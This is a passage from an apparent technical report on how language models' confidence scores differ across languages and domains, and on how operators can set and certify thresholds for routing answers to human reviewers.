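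The gap was about half as large on elementary mathematics, where most answer options are numbers and there is less text in the African language. The smaller gap also fits either explanation.

Stated confidence also had a gap between languages, with an AUROC of 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages. Its calibration error in the African languages was 0.56, compared with 0.43 for token probability, while in English both were 0.23. Asking for a confidence score changed the chosen answer on 27% of the African-language questions, which could have affected the comparison. But on the questions where the answer stayed the same, the error for stated confidence was still 0.11 higher.

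A third score, the agreement among ten sampled letters, behaved much like token probability. Since all three scores have a similar gap, the main cause is unlikely to be the way any one of them turns probabilities into confidence.

### The share of questions a model can answer at its English error rate

AUROC doesn't show how many answers a system could safely give without a person. Grimbly measured this with *coverage-to-match-risk*, the largest share of questions a model can answer in a language while its error rate stays within its English error rate:

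$$C_L = \max \{\kappa : r_L(\kappa) \le r_{\mathrm{en}}\}$$

Here $r_L(\kappa)$ is the selective error in language $L$ when the model answers only the share $\kappa$ of questions it is most confident about, and $r_{\mathrm{en}}$ is its error rate on all English questions. Coverage in English is 100% by definition.

On AfriMMLU, coverage in the African languages averaged 7.6% (95% interval: 5.1% to 10.4%). It was highest in Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% in most of the others. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised coverage to 50.8%. To see why even a perfect ranking couldn't do better, suppose a model gets 69 of 100 questions right in English, an error rate of 31%, and 35 of 100 right in another language. In that language, it could give all 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones before its error rate passed 31%, for a coverage of 50%.

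Low accuracy thus lowered coverage from 100% to about 51%, and poor ranking caused the rest of the drop. Recalibrating each language separately reduced the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left coverage unchanged, because it didn't change the order of the answers. A monitor can therefore look well calibrated in a language even when almost none of the answers can be safely accepted.

Grimbly chose the best cutoff using the same answers it used to measure the result, so a system that sets its cutoff in advance may do worse. The result also depends heavily on the model's accuracy, so an operator with a stronger model would need to recalculate it.

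### Overconfidence from instruction tuning

Developers usually train a base model further on examples of instructions and good responses, a step called instruction tuning. The tokenizer normally stays the same, so comparing a model before and after this step shows how much confidence can change for other reasons. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models on instruction data in widely used languages. They then tested them on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages. These are the averages for one of the tuning sets:

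| Model | Measure | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy | 32.6% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| | Calibration error | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.8% |
| | Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Mistral 7B | Accuracy | 35.4% | 37.2% | 37.4% |
| | Calibration error | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |

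Tuning made all three models less calibrated on this test, and their accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points. In Yoruba, which wasn't in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. The tuning caused this overconfidence, but an operator could easily blame the tokenizer.

But on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages, the same tuning raised Mistral's accuracy from 23.8% to 27.5% and slightly lowered its calibration error, from 0.150 to 0.132. The damage also varied between models, from negligible in Mistral to large in Gemma.

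Label smoothing reduced most of the harm. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct next token. Label smoothing lowers that target slightly, here to about 0.9, and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary. This worked without any tuning data in the affected languages, but only operators who tune the model can use it. Others can recalibrate the scores with graded answers.

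### Checks for a system in use

An operator can't retrain a commercial model with another tokenizer, but can test most of the other explanations. The following checks assume that the grader is about equally reliable in each language. The first few need only a few hundred questions, with translations reviewed by a fluent speaker.

1. **Make the answers equally long.** Turn the questions into multiple choice with single-letter answers, and confirm that each letter is one token. If the confidence gap nearly disappears, the cause probably lies in how the model writes its answers, including their token counts and alternative spellings. If the gap is as large as before, correcting for answer length won't close it.
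2. **Use a score without token probabilities.** Return to free answers, sample 20 per question at temperature 1, and count how many share a meaning. If this score has no gap but the sequence probability does, token counts or wording are likely causes. If both have a gap, the model is probably less certain of the meaning too, unless the program that groups the answers works badly in that language.
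3. **Change the script.** For a language with two scripts, ask the same questions in both and record token counts, accuracy and confidence. If accuracy is equal but confidence is lower in the script with more tokens, splitting is a strong suspect. If accuracy also falls, the model may simply know that script less well. If nothing changes despite very different token counts, splitting probably matters little.
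4. **Compare models that share a tokenizer.** Use two sizes of the same model, or a base model and its tuned version. If the gap changes while the token counts stay the same, training or model size accounts for at least the change. Comparing models from different companies says less, because their tokenizers and training data both differ.
5. **Match accuracy and difficulty.** Calculate the gap on all questions, against harder English questions with the same accuracy, and at equal English difficulty. If only the accuracy-matched gap disappears, the score may be about as good as it would be on equally hard English questions, and a more accurate model may help more than a new score. If a gap remains at equal accuracy, the score itself may be weaker in that language.

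The third check needs a fairly large sample. With 500 questions, if the model answers a fifth of them correctly in only one of the two scripts, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 4 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gap the size of the one in Kazakh, but not the smaller gaps in Uzbek or Crimean Tatar.

Cutting English words into small tokens is a poor way to imitate a heavily split language such as Yoruba, because English is rarely split that way in training, whereas the model learned Yoruba with its tokenizer's usual splits. A drop in confidence would show that the model is sensitive to unfamiliar splits, which Ghosh and Jyothi already found for accuracy. It wouldn't show how much the usual splits contribute to the gap in Yoruba.

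## Setting thresholds for monitoring in several languages and domains

An operator may never find out what causes a confidence gap, but still has to decide which answers to send automatically and which to pass to a person. With several languages, the thresholds also determine which users get more wrong answers and which wait longer.

### Three aims that conflict

An operator could try to equalize coverage, selective error or the false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers that the system sends to a person).

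If $a$ is accuracy, $\kappa$ coverage and $r$ selective error, the system answers a share $\kappa(1-r)$ of all requests both automatically and correctly. The false-alarm rate is therefore

$$F = 1 - \frac{\kappa(1-r)}{a}$$

If two languages have the same coverage and selective error but different accuracy, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless no correct answer goes out automatically.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 requests correctly in English and 600 of 1,000 in Yoruba, and the score separates right from wrong answers equally well in both. The English threshold stays fixed, and the operator chooses the Yoruba threshold to match one of the English values:

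| | Coverage | Selective error | False-alarm rate | Wrong automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74% | 2.7% | 20% | 20 |
| Yoruba, equal coverage | 74% | 24.3% | 7% | 180 |
| Yoruba, equal selective error | 18.5% | 2.7% | 70% | 5 |
| Yoruba, equal false-alarm rate | 56% | 14.3% | 20% | 80 |

With equal coverage, Yoruba speakers get nine times as many wrong answers as English speakers. With equal selective error, 815 of the 1,000 Yoruba requests go to a person, although the model had answered 420 of those correctly. Yoruba speakers then wait longer, and the operator pays for more reviewers who read Yoruba. With an equal false-alarm rate, Yoruba speakers get some of the extra errors and some of the extra waiting.

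Equal selective error is safer where a wrong answer can do serious harm, but it may leave little to automate. In Grimbly's tests, models could answer only 7.6% of questions in African languages while keeping to their English error rate. An operator who ranks scores within each language and accepts the same share of each gets equal coverage, even without intending to.

### One threshold of 0.9 in 51 languages

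The simplest choice is one threshold for every language. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* on three decision models: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. Such a model takes a question with a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. The models had to choose which of 59 intents, such as setting an alarm, matched a user's request to a voice assistant. Each model received the same 1,000 requests in 51 languages, and the system handled a request automatically if the top option had a probability of at least 0.9.

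In one example, gpt-6-luna correctly recognized a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, but only the English probability was above the threshold.

To measure this effect, Yao and colleagues compared each language with English on the requests that a model got right in both. They subtracted the share of these requests that cleared the threshold in that language from the share that did in English, then averaged the differences over the 50 languages. They wrote down this analysis before sending the requests.

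| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lead on requests right in both languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Lowest coverage | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
| Selective error in English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error | 8.1% (Javanese) | 7.0% (Albanian) | 8.2% (Albanian) |

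English led in all 150 combinations of model and language. On gpt-6-luna, the lead ranged from 2 points over Japanese and Russian to 37 over Javanese.

On gpt-6-luna, coverage differed from the English value by up to 32 points, but calibration error differed by at most 1.8 points in any language, so it didn't reveal the gap. A model that is right 66% of the time with an average confidence of 0.66 can be as well calibrated as one that is right 78% of the time with an average confidence of 0.78, but fewer of its answers will usually reach 0.9.

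The share of all requests that the model answered correctly but the system sent to a person follows from three standard figures:

$$\text{correct and sent to a person} = \text{accuracy} - \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective error})$$

For gpt-6-luna, this is 0.78 − 0.59 × 0.949 = 0.22 in English and 0.66 − 0.36 × 0.942 = 0.32 in Swahili. Out of 1,000 requests in each language, people would handle about 220 English and 320 Swahili requests that the model answered correctly. Dividing these shares by the model's accuracy in each language gives false-alarm rates of 28% in English and 49% in Swahili.

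Lower accuracy explains only part of the coverage gap. When Yao and colleagues recalculated coverage as if 75% of the answers were correct in every language, coverage in English was still 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points above the average for the other languages. Awkward translations don't explain the gap, because it also appeared when the English text was the translation. Native speakers of 16 African languages wrote 622 requests, which people translated into English, and the English versions cleared the threshold 25 to 33 percentage points more often.

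As in Grimbly's single-letter tests, answer length can't have caused this gap, because the models chose from the same 59 options in every language. The token counts of the requests may have contributed, though. In a system that scores free text, the length of the answers could add to the gap.

Training can narrow the gap. A smaller classifier, fine-tuned on this task in all 51 languages, had an English lead of only 1.8 points. But it was overconfident, and in the worst language, 13.9% of its automatic answers were wrong.

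On other tasks, a shared threshold fails mainly by letting errors through. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open decision models on matched questions in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. A threshold that gave a selective error (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) of 5% in English gave 10% in Tamil. Coverage was also lower in Tamil, at 80% compared with 85% in English. An operator therefore has to check both coverage and selective error in each language.

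### A threshold for each language

With a separate threshold for each language, the operator can aim for the same selective error everywhere. Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds to a 5% error target on half of the requests and measured coverage on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits:

| | English coverage | Average coverage in the other languages | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|
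| gpt-6-luna | 57.8% | 40.5% | 17.3 points |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 81.1% | 63.1% | 18.0 points |
| Perplexity Decider | 86.7% | 67.8% | 18.9 points |

Separate thresholds can't make a model more accurate or its confidence better at finding errors. In Du and colleagues' study, restoring 95% accuracy in every language reduced coverage to an average of 73% outside English and to 60% in Tamil. The models' AUROC was 0.853 in Tamil, compared with 0.895 on the same questions in English.

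In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in Jev, a commercial decision model. Its calibration error was no higher in Indonesia's regional languages than in Indonesian, but its confidence ranked errors less well in the regional languages on all three test sets.

If a language needs a strict threshold, a smaller model can handle some of the flagged requests. Fadli and colleagues passed Jev's least confident 10% to 30% of answers to a small classifier trained on local text. The combination did at least as well as the better of the two models alone. Human reviewers could then handle only the requests on which both models are unsure.

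A threshold fitted to an error target often misses that target on new requests. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, selective error on the second half exceeded 5% in about half of the combinations of language and split. This is expected because they chose the lowest threshold that kept error within 5% on the first half, which left no safety margin.

### How many graded answers a threshold needs

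To add a safety margin, Yao and colleagues used a statistical test that certifies a threshold:

1. Start with a strict threshold, such as 0.99. Count the graded answers that clear it, $n$, and the errors among them, $e$.
2. Calculate the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were 5%.
3. If this probability is at most 10%, the threshold passes. Repeat the test with the next lower threshold.
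4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, send every request to a person.

If future requests resemble the graded ones, the chosen threshold keeps the true selective error at or below 5% with at least 90% probability. At least 45 graded answers must clear the first threshold, even if all of them are correct, because $0.95^{45}$ is 0.099, just under the allowed 0.10. One error raises the minimum to 77. If only 40% of answers clear that threshold, getting 45 of them takes about 113 graded answers.

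The table shows how often the test certified any threshold, across all languages and random samples:

| Graded answers per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

The operator should start the list of thresholds at a value that enough answers reach, and choose that value before looking at the grades. When the list began at 1.00 instead of 0.99, the test certified nothing for Microsoft-Decision-1 or Perplexity Decider, because their probabilities never reached 1.00 and the test failed at the first step.

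Fewer graded answers are enough if accuracy only needs to be close to the target on average. Du and colleagues fitted thresholds to a target of 95% accuracy. Accuracy on new questions averaged 93.7% when they used 50 graded answers, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. These are averages over many models and samples, so a single threshold could miss the target by more.

Recalibrating the probabilities in each language takes a similar number of labels. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, $T$, before the softmax, and a $T$ above 1 usually lowers confidence. In Du and colleagues' tests, fitting $T$ separately for each language left the average calibration error at 4.1% with 50 graded answers and lowered it to 3.5% with 100 and 2.9% with 500. But for two models built on Qwen3.5, the average rose from 4.8% to 8.9% even with 500 graded answers. Using the English $T$ in other languages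 overcorrected and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points on average.

Training a new classifier takes more data. Fadli and colleagues found that in 9 of 10 regional languages, classifiers needed more than 500 labelled examples per language to match Jev, which used none.

The graded requests should come from real users. Translating an English test with a language model is cheaper but can make the questions too easy. In Du and colleagues' study, the models' accuracy on a Tamil reading test was 15.3 points lower than in English when people translated the questions, but 6.2 points lower when a language model translated them. A threshold fitted to the machine-translated version would probably be too lenient.

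### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction is another way to set a threshold with a guarantee. The version used by Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, works on questions with fixed options:

1. For each of $n$ graded requests, subtract the probability of the correct option from 1.
2. Sort the results and take the value in position $(n+1) \times 0.9$, rounded up. With 99 graded requests, this is the 90th smallest. Call it $q$.
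3. For a new request, list every option with a probability of at least $1-q$.
4. If the list has exactly one option, give that answer automatically. Otherwise, send the request to a person.

If $q$ is 0.7, the list contains every option with a probability of at least 0.3. A request with probabilities of 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13 has one option on its list and gets an automatic answer, while a request with 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 has two and goes to a person. The list contains the correct option for at least 90% of requests, provided that new requests resemble the graded ones. This share is called set coverage, and it differs from the coverage in the rest of the section.

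Vangala and Vangala trained a small classifier to sort news into seven topics in 16 African languages. With one value of $q$ for all languages, set coverage was 90% overall but only 77.5% in Somali. Using a separate $q$ for each language brought coverage to between 89% and 91% in every language. In Somali, the share of automatic answers that were correct rose from 79.5% to 94.4%, but the share of requests sent to a person also rose, from 9.5% to 42.9%.

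One recommendation is to use 100 to 200 graded examples per language. With 20 examples, set coverage was on target on average, but it varied between samples with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. This fell to about 3 points with 100 examples and 2 with 200.

This is fewer than the certification test needs, partly because the guarantee is weaker. It limits wrong automatic answers to 10% of all requests, not 10% of automatic answers. When the system judged the sentiment of tweets, it sent 85% of those in Xitsonga, a southern African language, to a person. The guarantee would then allow 10 errors among the 15 automatic answers in every 100 requests. Yao and colleagues applied the method to gpt-6-luna on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Set coverage met its target, but up to 24% of the automatic answers in a language were wrong. An operator with an error target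 for automatic answers still has to measure selective error directly.

Languages with equal set coverage also differed in the share of requests answered automatically. On the voice-assistant requests, using a separate $q$ for each language widened the gap between English and the language with the fewest automatic answers from 30 to 51 percentage points. Part of the increase came from gpt-6-luna rounding its probabilities to two decimals. With a different conformal score, the gap grew only from 30 to 35 points.

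If reviewers see the lists, the length of each list matters too. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) describes randomized trials in which people used such lists to make decisions. Equalizing the lists' coverage between groups led to unequal results, and the paper discusses equal list length as an alternative aim.

### Translating requests into English

Yao and colleagues also had a language model, gpt-5.4-mini, translate every request into English before classification:

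| English lead, in points | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9, original requests | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Threshold 0.9, translated requests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 5% error target, original requests | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| 5% error target, translated requests | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

The first two rows compare requests answered correctly in both languages, and the last two compare coverage on all requests. Translation nearly closed the gap between the languages at a fixed threshold of 0.9. At a common error target, it clearly narrowed English's lead on two of the models, but the change on gpt-6-luna could be due to chance.

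More automation can also bring more errors. In Swahili, translation raised gpt-6-luna's coverage from 36% to 58% and its selective error from 5.8% to 7.1%. An operator who adds translation should therefore refit the thresholds.

The test requests were originally in English, and translation restored the original wording for 18% of them. The improvement was about as large for the half of the translations that differed most from the original, so restored wording probably doesn't explain it.

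The best language to translate into may be one other than English. In Fadli and colleagues' tests, replacing sentences in regional languages with their Indonesian versions raised Jev's accuracy by up to 37.2 points. The Indonesian sentences were the human-written originals, so machine translation would probably help less.

Translation may not help with questions about local culture. In *MultiNRC* (2025), a set of reasoning questions written in several languages, translating the questions into English improved results in mathematics but made a negligible difference for cultural questions. This fits what Xue and colleagues found for confidence on local questions. A system could translate only questions in subjects where tests show a benefit.

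The system also has to translate written answers back into the user's language. The confidence score applies to the English answer, so it doesn't reflect mistakes in that translation.

### Reasoning in English

An operator can also ask the model to reason in English about the original question instead of translating it. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues tested this in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (2026), using multiple-choice questions in 22 languages and nine ways of estimating uncertainty. Reasoning in English closed the gap in uncertainty estimation between languages with little training data and those with plenty. They conclude that models understand questions in languages with little training data fairly well but are weaker at generating text in them.

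Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accuracy, attributing most of the gap between languages in reasoning models to failures to understand the question and represent its meaning in English. Both conclusions could be right, because reasoning in English may make confidence more reliable without correcting a misread question. An operator should therefore check accuracy as well as AUROC after changing the reasoning language.

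If the score uses the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, reasoning in English also removes differences in fertility from that part of the text. But Alfarano and colleagues found that probabilities worked best in smaller models, while stated confidence worked best in larger ones.

English reasoning is harder to check for users and reviewers who don't read English. Qi, Chen and colleagues, in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, found that prompting models to reason in the user's language made the reasoning more readable but the answers less accurate. Reviewers could instead read a translation of the English reasoning, though the translation may contain errors.

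### Thresholds for different domains

The same problems arise between subjects. In *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) tested how well token entropy detects errors on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The AUROC was 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics. At 0.55, a stricter threshold rejects right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so mathematics needs a different score rather than a different threshold.

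If several domains share a threshold, the overall error rate among accepted answers (selective error) also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose 4% of accepted answers are wrong in an easy domain and 16% in a hard one. If each domain provides half of the accepted answers, selective error is 10%. If the hard domain's share grows to three quarters, selective error rises to 13%, although the model and threshold are the same.

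Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, simulated such shifts. A single threshold exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials. Their remedy sorts questions into nested groups: all questions, each domain, and each level of difficulty within a domain. It has four steps:

1. Drop any group with fewer than 30 graded answers.
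2. Starting with the smallest groups, find the loosest threshold that passes a test like the one above. Make the test stricter as the number of groups grows, so that all the guarantees hold together.
3. For each wider group, fit a threshold using only the questions that its smaller groups didn't accept. These tend to be harder than average.
4. For a new question, try the threshold of its smallest group first, then those of the wider groups. If none accepts it, abstain.

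On a set of science questions, two of the three models stayed within the budget in all 500 trials, but coverage was 22 to 37 points lower than with a single threshold. On harder questions, one of those two models abstained every time.

Separate thresholds for languages and domains may not be enough, because the two interact. In Du and colleagues' data, the type of test explained 24% of the variation in accuracy loss, language explained 13%, and the combination of the two explained another 35%. In Swahili, for example, overconfidence grew by 11.6 points on safety questions but hardly changed on reasoning questions. A threshold fitted to Swahili customer requests may therefore be unsafe for detecting toxic Swahili messages.

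An operator with five languages and four domains needs 6,000 graded answers to fit a threshold for every combination, at 300 answers each. It makes sense to start with the combinations that have the most requests or the most harmful errors. For the others, the operator can use the strictest threshold among similar groups, which is cautious but has no guarantee.

A threshold may also work less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained a classifier to tell simple sentences from complex ones, then tested it on encyclopedia articles, some in new languages. Its F1, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.83 to 0.68. They report that softmax probabilities became less reliable after such shifts, while Monte Carlo dropout gave steadier thresholds. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times with random parts of the network switched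 off and combines the results. It takes more computation and requires access to the model itself, which users of most commercial models don't have.

A shared threshold can fail badly in a language missing from the classifier's training data. Vangala and Vangala's tweet classifier had no training data in Oromo. With the shared threshold, it labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets automatically, and only 33.8% of those labels were correct, about the same as guessing among three options. A threshold fitted to Oromo sent 96.8% of the tweets to a person.

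### A monitoring procedure

1. **Log each request.** Record its language, script and domain, the model version, the number of tokens in the question and the answer, the token probabilities, the final score, the threshold and the decision. With the token probabilities saved, the operator can later try a different score without running the model again.
2. **Handle uncertain language labels.** Language identification is less reliable for languages with little data and for short messages. If it is unsure, apply the strictest threshold among the likely languages.
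3. **Grade a random sample of automatic answers in every group.** Otherwise people see only the requests that failed the threshold, and nobody notices the errors that cleared it. With 300 graded answers and a selective error of 5%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.
4. **Use the reviewers' work to count false alarms.** Let reviewers answer a request before they see the model's answer, then record whether the two agree. This measures how many correct answers the system sends to people, without separate grading.
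5. **Report results by group.** For each combination of language and domain, give the number of requests, coverage, selective error, false-alarm rate, waiting time and median number of tokens per answer. Show margins of error, and merge groups that are too small to interpret.
6. **Send a fixed set of questions every week.** A provider can change a model without changing its name. Some variation is normal. When Yao and colleagues sent the same requests to gpt-6-luna on two days, about 6% of the decisions at the threshold differed. A much larger change is a reason to investigate.
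7. **Refit when the evidence calls for it.** With a 5% target, 17 or more errors among 200 graded answers would occur by chance in only about 2% of samples. A lasting change in coverage or in the mix of requests is also a reason to grade a new sample. If coverage has fallen, check accuracy before lowering the threshold, because the model may really have become worse.

Some changes to the system make earlier measurements invalid even if the reports still look normal:

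| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Model with a different tokenizer | Token counts, length corrections, reference samples, recalibration and thresholds |
| New version with the same tokenizer | Everything above except the token counts of fixed texts |
| New prompt, translation system or reasoning language | Grade a new sample and refit the thresholds |
| New grading program | Repeat the human check of its grades in every language |
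| New language or domain | Send all requests to a person until there are enough graded answers to fit a threshold |

The operator can reuse the test questions and lists of accepted spellings after changing models, but the new model's answers must be graded separately. Before switching, the operator can run the new model on recent requests without sending out its answers, and use those answers to set its thresholds.
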